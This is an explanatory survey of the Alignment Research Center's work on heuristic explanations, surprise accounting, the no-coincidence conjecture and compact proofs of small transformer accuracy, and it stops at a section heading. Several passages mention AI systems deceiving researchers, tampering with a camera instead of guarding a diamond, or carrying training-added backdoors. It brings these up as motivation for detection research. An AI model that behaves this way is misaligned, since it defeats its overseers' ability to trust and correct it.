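ARC's explanation of the gliders took shortcuts, such as treating most cells as independent and leaving out gliders that form later. To search for such explanations automatically, researchers would need rules for when these shortcuts are legitimate and a measure of how much an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC has worked on both, mostly with mathematical quantities and small logic circuits.

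### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they cannot calculate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind many of these estimates. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, we provisionally multiply them:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near 10,000 has about an 11% chance of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with a probability of about 1.2%, so we expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. A deviation this large occasionally happens by chance, just as 100 tosses of a coin with a 1.2% chance of heads occasionally give four heads.

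An overlooked connection is a more serious problem. For example, the same calculation predicts just as many pairs of primes x and x + 1, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. For twin primes, accounting for even and odd numbers raises the estimate, because if x is odd, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate again, to about 30% above the original. Christiano and colleagues would be very surprised by another large correction, but nobody has proved that there is none.

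The rule also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes. Unless we account for even numbers, it gives the same probability to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is false because one of the two is always even and 2 is the only even prime. A probability of this kind accounts for chance but not for the risk that someone has missed a connection between the numbers.

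### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁ to πₘ, and returns a best guess, G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It returns a guess even without arguments and may change it when someone adds an argument, but it does not look for arguments itself.

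ARC gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. Calculating √101 gives a digit of 5, and adding this as an argument raises the estimate to 90.5. Adding a second argument, that the digit for √102 is 4, lowers the estimate back to 90.

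Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimate of Y should not be negative if it is given a proof that Y is at least 0, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

They do not require every argument to improve the estimate. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, so that the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed.

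A logic circuit combines TRUE and FALSE values through a series of gates, and the simplest estimator for it treats the inputs of every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues apply this estimator to a small circuit whose last gate outputs TRUE when its two inputs differ. The estimated probability that each input is TRUE is 3/8, so the estimate for the output is 2 · 3/8 · 5/8, or 47%. The correct figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because the two inputs depend on a shared value. They also designed an estimator that tracks any correlations included in the arguments, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

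### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

In 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC used a larger circuit to show how one could score explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the score as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The surprise of an explanation is the number of bits of surprise in all the choices in the circuit that had to come out right for it to work.

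Hilton's circuit has eight inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The top half of the circuit combines the eight inputs with four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half does this with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the wires, apparently at random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

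Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter the circuit, exactly one of the two counterparts has a NOT gate. Everywhere else, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, including the pair formed by the final gate's two inputs, and each adds one bit to the explanation. With the bit for the final gate, the total is 16 bits.

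This pattern makes counterparts tend towards opposite values. At the entrance they are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If one pair of counterparts enters an AND gate and the other an OR gate, the outputs are exact opposites too. If both gates are ANDs, the outputs are never both TRUE, and if both are ORs, they are both TRUE half the time. Averaged over these two cases, both outputs are TRUE a quarter of the time, the same as for independent values. Since the explanation includes no pattern in the gates, matching and differing gates are equally likely, and the correlation halves to −0.5. Two more layers halve it twice more, to −0.125. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits.

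Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. These seven pairs add another seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half computes the exact negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
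| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates alone hardly lower the total, but the complete explanation depends on them. A search that added one pattern at a time and required a large improvement at each step would have missed that explanation.

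There is probably no better explanation, because Hilton chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the halves with an OR gate. The total also agrees with a count of circuits. A circuit of this shape involves 45 choices, because each of its 15 gates could be AND or OR and each of the 30 gate inputs could have a NOT. The complete pattern determines 23 of these choices and leaves 22 open, so one circuit in 2²³, or about eight million, follows it. This is far more likely than 256 coins all landing heads.

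The complete explanation happens to be a proof, while the two before it are only estimates. ARC does not expect proofs to be feasible for large networks, because a proof must bound every way the parts could interact, and it is hard to prove that no hidden structure exists. A good explanation can go beyond the evidence that prompted it. If someone had run the circuit on a sample of inputs and concluded only that it outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, the 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and it implies that the output is always TRUE.

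### How the reference class sets the price

Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only because Hilton compares the circuit with others in which every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. He calls this set of circuits the reference class and accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If a gate could instead be any of the 16 functions of two values, with the NOTs built in, the final gate would take four bits, as would each of the seven pairs of gates. The complete explanation would then take 32 bits instead of 23.

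In a smaller circuit, the choice of reference class can determine which explanation has the lower total. With five inputs there are 32 cases, and pointing out the final OR leaves 13.3 bits. In Hilton's reference class, the total is 14.3 bits for this explanation and 14 for the complete one. In the class with 16 functions, the totals are 17.3 and 20, so it is better to point out the OR gate and attribute the rest to chance. Hilton wants to allow explanations that use several reference classes, perhaps even some that correspond to no exact probability distribution, but considers the problem unresolved.

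The score resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing the model that describes a dataset in the fewest bits. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says it is applied differently. If the dataset consists of the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, minimum description length selects a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE, or "x₁ OR NOT x₁" if the circuit must use the available gates. Either would be a simpler circuit, whereas surprise accounting has to explain why the existing one behaves as it does. This matters to anyone looking for a correspondence, because a simpler model with the same outputs, like the faster simulation F′ in Christiano's notes, would reveal nothing about the variables in the original.

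### Counting bits and counting compute

Christiano's 2021 algorithm counts operations and ignores length, and surprise accounting does the reverse. The two measures broadly agree for Hilton's circuit. Running all 256 inputs takes 3,840 gate evaluations, while comparing the halves takes a few dozen steps.

They differ on lookup tables because every entry in a table adds bits. ARC asks whether a table is an acceptable explanation when a network has memorised facts. Under ARC's scoring, an explanation of how the network generalises is better than the table if its total is lower. Otherwise, the table is good enough.

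For a short program that takes a long time to run, the preferences are reversed. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. This description is short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. This would in effect account for both bits and compute.

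Surprise accounting scores explanations of what a given network does. It doesn't choose between correspondences, and if developers counted bits to make that choice, the indirect correspondence would again have an advantage because its description is short. Telling a real cat from a hacked camera would still require a method such as mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Errors that nobody can predict

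A score ranks explanations, but neither it nor the six properties determine what an estimator should conclude from them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) therefore examines a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

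In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations expresses a similar idea: my best guess of what I will believe after learning more is what I believe now. The corresponding property for estimators is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it. In the example with the square roots, someone who has calculated only √101 has an estimate of 90.5. They should also expect an estimate of 90.5 after calculating √102, although it will in fact fall to 90. A second property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator see no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another, provided that the first estimate already takes account of the arguments behind the second.

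ARC found both properties hard to use. An estimator could satisfy the equation just by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′). The equation also concerns how the estimator estimates its own output, so it does not help determine what the estimator should return for ordinary quantities.

ARC then replaced the outer estimate with an actual average over many quantities Y, and required that the errors be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors. Linear regression can achieve this in principle. But for one simple problem, estimating the average product of correlated random variables, ARC proved that computing the regression weights can be as hard as the hardest problems in a large class with no known fast method.

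Regression can also give absurd answers. The permanent of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. One can estimate it from the row sums as R = (a + b)(c + d)/2, from the column sums as C = (a + c)(b + d)/2, or from the grand total as M = (a + b + c + d)²/8. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the best linear combination of these estimates is 0.8(R + C) − 0.4M. For a table with a single 1 and three zeros, this gives −0.05, although the permanent of a table without negative entries cannot be negative. ARC knows of a more natural combination, R · C/M, but it fails the requirement about errors. ARC gave up this version of the requirement and left open how to state it correctly. It has since turned to modelling the statistics of a network's activations layer by layer.

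### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of π instead of 10%, he would expect that someone could explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

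ARC first considered circuits that always output TRUE, as Hilton's does, but this did not work. Many kinds of random circuit have a constant output, so the behaviour is not surprising. A program could also confirm it fairly well by trying a few inputs, without any explanation.

The conjecture instead concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and always give different outputs for different inputs. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the probability that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Still, some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

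ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, and V serves as the heuristic estimator. V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies an arbitrarily stronger one. ARC has said that a real counterexample might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction.

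Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise what looks like an outrageous coincidence might be common. They found that for very wide networks to have this property, the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be nonlinear and average to zero when its input is a standard normal number.

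The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, the correlation approaches 0 instead.

Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where the coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. As written, however, the coincidence doesn't seem rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one such input per network. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of networks have none, so no checking program could accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks. Looking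 at only half of the outputs would probably help, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) inputs that make them all negative.

The networks are also at a disadvantage because Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks as an inverse power of the width, whereas in random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

### Matolcsi's objections and Hilton's replies

Even if the conjecture that explanations exist is true, we still need a way to find them. ARC suggests writing an explanation with adjustable parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires in the circuit, and using gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. These parameters would have to be optimised while the network is training, partly so that the explanation can account for any backdoor that training adds.

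David Matolcsi worked on these plans at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published his objections after leaving. He doubts the no-coincidence principle itself. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain square tables of 1s and −1s exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

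Matolcsi's main worry concerns regularities in the training data. If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, not in the network, so researchers explaining the network have to accept this continuation as a brute fact. But if they also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they have learned nothing about whether it is deceiving them. Matolcsi sees no clear way to separate the regularities that researchers can accept as brute facts from those they need to explain.

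Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search for the best explanation might use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model does not use. This would improve the score in bits, because one law replaces two separate facts, and the score doesn't count the compute needed to find the law. The search could therefore use far more compute than training the model did, and run out of resources before it reached anything related to deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

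Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. We expect food in a shop because competent employees have the job of putting it there, though we rarely know the details. For the diamond in the SmartVault, the corresponding explanation would be that a competent AI has the goal of making the camera show a diamond. This explanation is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

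Some defenders of ARC's plan answer that gradient descent already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from something more general, so a well-designed score could do the same for explanations. Matolcsi replies that the task is harder for explanations, because they must cover deception even where it contributes nothing to the network's performance, without also covering everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

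Hilton conceded much of this and considered false alarms in anomaly detection and regularities in data to be among the most serious objections. He thought the best case for the research held even without the full plan, because a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, as would a thorough understanding of a network's parts. Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires a solution for regularities in data. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that any realistic application to alignment does, since the relevant models learn from real data. But he did not think this problem was harder than defining heuristic explanations, and he expected it to become much more concrete once a definition existed.

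Winer has since described a partial answer. Training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world that way. Researchers could therefore use samples to learn how often users ask for homework help, while still deriving what the model does with those requests from its weights. The Alignment Research Center has spent very little time on this. It also does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, and Winer would regard continued failure there as "a huge red flag".

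## A transformer that finds the largest number: explanation by proof

Researchers have turned an account of how one very small transformer's weights work into both proofs and a heuristic estimate. The proofs are in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which was written with funding from the Alignment Research Center. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and it can be shorter when the researchers understand the network better.

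### How the network finds the largest number

The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 (K is 4 in the main experiments) and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, which usually follows attention in a transformer layer. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

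At the last position, the attention head computes a score for every number in the sequence and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each number has a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The head averages these lists using the weights, and the model outputs the answer with the highest value in the average.

The scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which gives it about 3.4 times as much weight. The lists copy numbers above about 6, because the highest value in each of those lists is the one for the number itself, on average about 22 above the others. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but only about one random sequence in 10,000 consists entirely of them.

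The rest of the network matters little, including the effect of a number's position in the sequence and a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. Removing the effect of position on the scores changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

With the average figures, in the sequence 12, 37, 40, 5 the number 40 gets about 98% of the weight and 37 gets most of the rest. The sequence 39, 39, 40, 39 is much harder, because 40 gets only 53% of the weight, which is just enough. If increasing a number by 1 multiplied its weight by less than 3, the three 39s together would get more weight than 40.

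### From the weights to a proof

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Explanations are therefore explicitly measured by the compute they require, as in Christiano's 2021 algorithm, except that a proof has to cover every case instead of a single sample.

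The simplest program runs the network on all 64^K sequences. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the weights, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64.

Another program needs much less compute because it uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets the earlier sequence 12, 37, 40, 5 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from the original, as in 12, 12, 40, 5 or 37, 37, 40, 5. Roughly, a mixture of 12 and 37 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone.

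The program therefore only has to check combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. There are about 87,000 of these for any sequence length, and the program checks each with different numbers of copies of the third number. It also assumes the worst order for the network, which makes little difference because position hardly matters. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the compute it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible input values, here 64.

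Checking each possible third number separately would take cubic compute, so the program uses the fact that larger numbers get more weight. For each possible largest number, it groups all numbers that are smaller by at least a chosen gap. It then assumes that the third number draws as much weight as any number in the group could and copies as badly as the worst one, even if these are two different numbers. If a sequence contains a number inside the gap, the program counts the network's answer as wrong.

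Worst cases like these cannot always occur together. Suppose two quantities depend on the same variable y, and one is always the negative of the other. If the first ranges from 0 to 10, the second ranges from −10 to 0, and their sum is always 0. Adding their separate minimums gives −10, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. The researchers reduce such errors by moving the average effect of y from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums. This step alone raises the guaranteed accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof from 35% to 70%.

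Some proofs also avoid calculating the full table of attention scores. The table has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that number could attend to. All the rows are nearly the same, so one list of 64 scores approximates every row, and the program only has to bound the remaining error.

The following figures are averages over the 151 networks with K = 4:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
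|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Basic sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also approximates the score table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also avoids multiplying out the score matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs below it add much smaller savings. At this size, some methods whose operation counts should grow more slowly take more operations than the basic sub-cubic proof.

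Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: running every sequence, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also trained 604 more networks, mostly for longer sequences. For K = 20, running every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about 2^29 operations, finishes in under two minutes, and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4%.

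### How understanding affects length and tightness

The last column of the table measures how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure used in the proof is right. Running the network on every sequence assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output values for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Across the strategies, proofs that left fewer of these numbers tended to be shorter.

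Understanding can also be more faithful to some networks than to others. A single list of scores described the score table better in some of the 151 networks than in others, and those with a better match tended to get a tighter guarantee from the same type of sub-cubic proof. For the strategy with the clearest trend, a straight line accounted for 41% of the variation with K = 4, but only 22% with K = 20.

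Across all strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give looser guarantees. Gross and colleagues identify this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the combined data. A proof that uses more understanding usually compresses the network more and loses more detail. A loose guarantee may reflect this lost detail, so it does not by itself show that an explanation is wrong.

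The researchers never found a low-compute way to verify the copying. They knew that the network copies numbers, but not how its matrices do this with only 32 activations for 64 numbers, so they had to calculate the whole copying table. They also acknowledge that the proofs produced no new kind of insight into the networks.

### Small errors that add up

Even a good explanation leaves small errors with no visible pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and 100 parts of a network each shift this lead up or down by 0.1. In the worst case, all the shifts reduce the lead, by 10 in total, so a proof that uses only their sizes cannot guarantee the answer. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift is typically about 1, and it cancels the whole lead only about 0.2% of the time. With 10,000 parts, the worst case is 1,000 and the typical total is about 10. The worst case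 grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the typical total grows with the square root of that number.

Gross and colleagues met this problem in the score table, which is the product of four matrices. They removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainders could change the difference between two scores. The true maximum was under 1.85 in the network they studied most closely, but they had to multiply the matrices to find this, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

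Without the full multiplication, the proof had to allow for the errors in the four matrices combining in the worst possible way. A method that still did part of the multiplication gave a limit of 5.67. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector gave 43. The best method whose compute grew only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97, and a cruder one gave 2,732.

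On the scale of these figures, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. The true error is therefore about a quarter of the effect of adding 1, while an error of 97 is about the effect of adding 14. With a limit of 97, the proof can show that the largest number gets more weight than another only if the largest is at least 14 higher. Only about 40% of random sequences have such a gap between the largest number and every smaller one. Replacing the limit of 5.67 with 97 lowered the guarantee for this network from 64% to 29%.

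They suspect that there is often no short explanation, understandable to people, of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) also list heuristic arguments as a possible remedy, along with sampling and fine-tuning the network.

### A heuristic estimate for the same kind of network

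In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) had already tried the heuristic approach on a network with the same design and K = 10. For sequences of distinct numbers, his estimator predicts soft accuracy, the average probability the network gives to the right answer.

The estimator goes through the 64 possible right answers one at a time. It divides the distribution of each uncertain quantity into tenths, from lowest to highest, and represents the quantity by the average of each tenth. To combine two quantities that it treats as independent, it calculates the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results, and averages them in groups of ten.

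For each right answer, the estimate takes these steps:

1. Calculate the distributions of the attention scores for the largest number and for a randomly chosen other number. Apart from the rounding into ten values, these are exact.
2. Convert the scores into attention weights, treating the scores of different numbers as independent.
3. Add up the effects of the largest number, the other numbers, the direct path and position on each possible answer, treating these effects as independent.
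4. Convert the totals into the probability that the network gives the right answer.

The independence assumptions are not quite right. In step 3, for instance, Wu treats the weight that a smaller number receives as independent of what the head copies from it, but both depend on that number. The number 39 gets more weight than 12, and that weight goes towards the answer 39.

The estimate took about three seconds and was 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990. Wu also made 100 damaged versions of the network by adding random noise to every parameter. For these, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. He was "somewhat satisfied", and thought it unlikely that he had unintentionally picked a method to fit the answer, because the estimator has few settings to adjust.

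The comparison with the proofs can only be rough, since Gross and colleagues used different networks, allowed repeated numbers, and counted each answer as right or wrong. Wu's formula for the heuristic estimate's running time suggests about five million elementary steps, ignoring constant factors. For K = 10, the basic sub-cubic proof takes about eight million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 67.4%, while the cubic proof takes about 270 million and guarantees at least 91.4%. With about as much compute as a sub-cubic proof, the heuristic estimate comes far closer to the truth, but without any guarantee.

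Wu did not work out how many bits of surprise his explanation contains, but strongly suspected that it exceeds what surprise accounting would allow.

### Certainty against scale

With a proof, a mistaken explanation of the network may lead the program to return a useless guarantee, but never one that is too high. Wu's estimator has no such protection, and it erred in the more dangerous direction on the damaged networks. The proofs also bound the accuracy on separate groups of sequences, so developers who expect different inputs after training can reweight the groups. The resulting guarantee may be weak if the new inputs fall mostly in groups where the bound is loose.

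However, even the best compact proof is weak for rare failures. The cubic proof for K = 4 guarantees only that the network's error rate is at most 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. Wu's estimate for the undamaged network implies that it gives wrong answers a total probability of 8 in 100,000, while the true figure is 10 in 100,000. An estimate that is off by a fifth is more useful for learning whether a failure is rare than a guarantee that is off by a factor of 60. But the estimate relies on independence assumptions about random inputs, so it offers little reassurance against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

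Heuristic estimates also seem more likely to work for large networks, because they do not have to assume that all errors add up in the same direction. This advantage depends on the errors being unrelated. Training could produce many small effects that reinforce one another, and an estimator that treated them as independent would miss the behaviour that developers were looking for.

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), Wu tested related estimators on small language models. They estimated the probability of rare outputs better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the output and corrects for that choice. In a small recurrent network, adjusting the weights to raise an estimate of accuracy often worked better than adjusting them to improve the standard training objective.

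Both approaches need an exact definition of what the network is supposed to do. "The largest of these numbers" is easy to define in terms of the inputs, but "a cat is in the room" is not, so a proof about a neural network that processes camera images would first need a correspondence that identifies the cat.

### Proofs for other networks

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. These networks include the second half of a transformer layer, which the largest-number networks lack. Earlier researchers had to test every input to describe what this part achieves. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron.

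This explanation let the researchers bound the error without testing every pair of numbers. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct result, while the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The researchers count any bound below 100% as informative, so these qualify, but the gap between the bounds and the actual errors again reflects small deviations that they could not track without a lot of compute.

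Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Two earlier groups had proposed different algorithms for the same networks, which learn to combine permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects). Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the others in it and a limit on how far the real network can differ from it.

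For permutations of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, using a third of the compute needed to run every input. The researchers could not use the earlier explanations alone to obtain an informative guarantee with less compute than running every input. A compact proof is a stricter test than an interchange intervention with a flexible map, because the map's computation would count towards the compute the proof requires. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the guarantee and simplicity by the compute required.

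All these proofs required people to study the network first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this step with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in several layers as combinations of a single set of features. The proof follows the description through the network and limits the error at each layer:

new error limit ≤ K_l · previous error limit + error added at this layer

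Here K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can multiply an error. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit on the total error after ten layers is about 10. This is the same problem as in the score table, but here it grows over more layers.

The researchers applied the idea to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. They obtained informative guarantees for single layers of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the simplest proof follows only the one with the largest effect. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for about 30% of the combined size of the effects on a neuron.

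They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features' effects. This raised the largest feature's share to 80% and the error in reconstructing the activations by about 20%. In one test on a middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A weaker penalty was enough for this result, and stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

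*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a different property, for networks that process images. Its algorithms search for a small part of a network that is guaranteed to agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers infinitely many images, but it doesn't ensure accuracy, because the small part also reproduces the network's mistakes.

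## Random networks: predicting behaviour with less compute than sampling

Gross and colleagues could judge a proof by its length and by how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy. A heuristic estimate has no guarantee, so it needs a different standard, and in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose sampling. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an algorithm that takes account of how a network works should, with the same compute, estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs.

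ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. Suppose developers have a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, and they want to train a model until the detector's average output is close to zero. Suppose also that the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and that the model's structure makes them independent. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs in total.

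### The matching sampling principle

If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. ARC writes the number of runs as 1/ε², so the root-mean-square error is proportional to ε.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture M has an estimator G that does at least as well. For any parameters θ there should be an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, so that G meets three conditions for every ε:

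- It takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it works from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

Here x is the random input we average over, and c, the context, is a second random input that stays fixed while we average. ARC added the context because an explanation could otherwise just contain the right answer. With a context, G has to estimate the average for a randomly chosen c, and a short explanation can't contain the answers for every c.

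ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples are enough to detect. A gap this large must have a cause. Perhaps several gates use the same inputs, in which case π can specify the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the 100 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to specify which bits matter, and G can check the combinations.

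The same example shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If G can check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it has to use an estimate of 50% for the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

Only G has to be able to use the explanation, so people don't need to understand it. ARC imagines it written in a formal language, possibly as large and as hard to read as the network itself.

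### What "mechanistic" forbids

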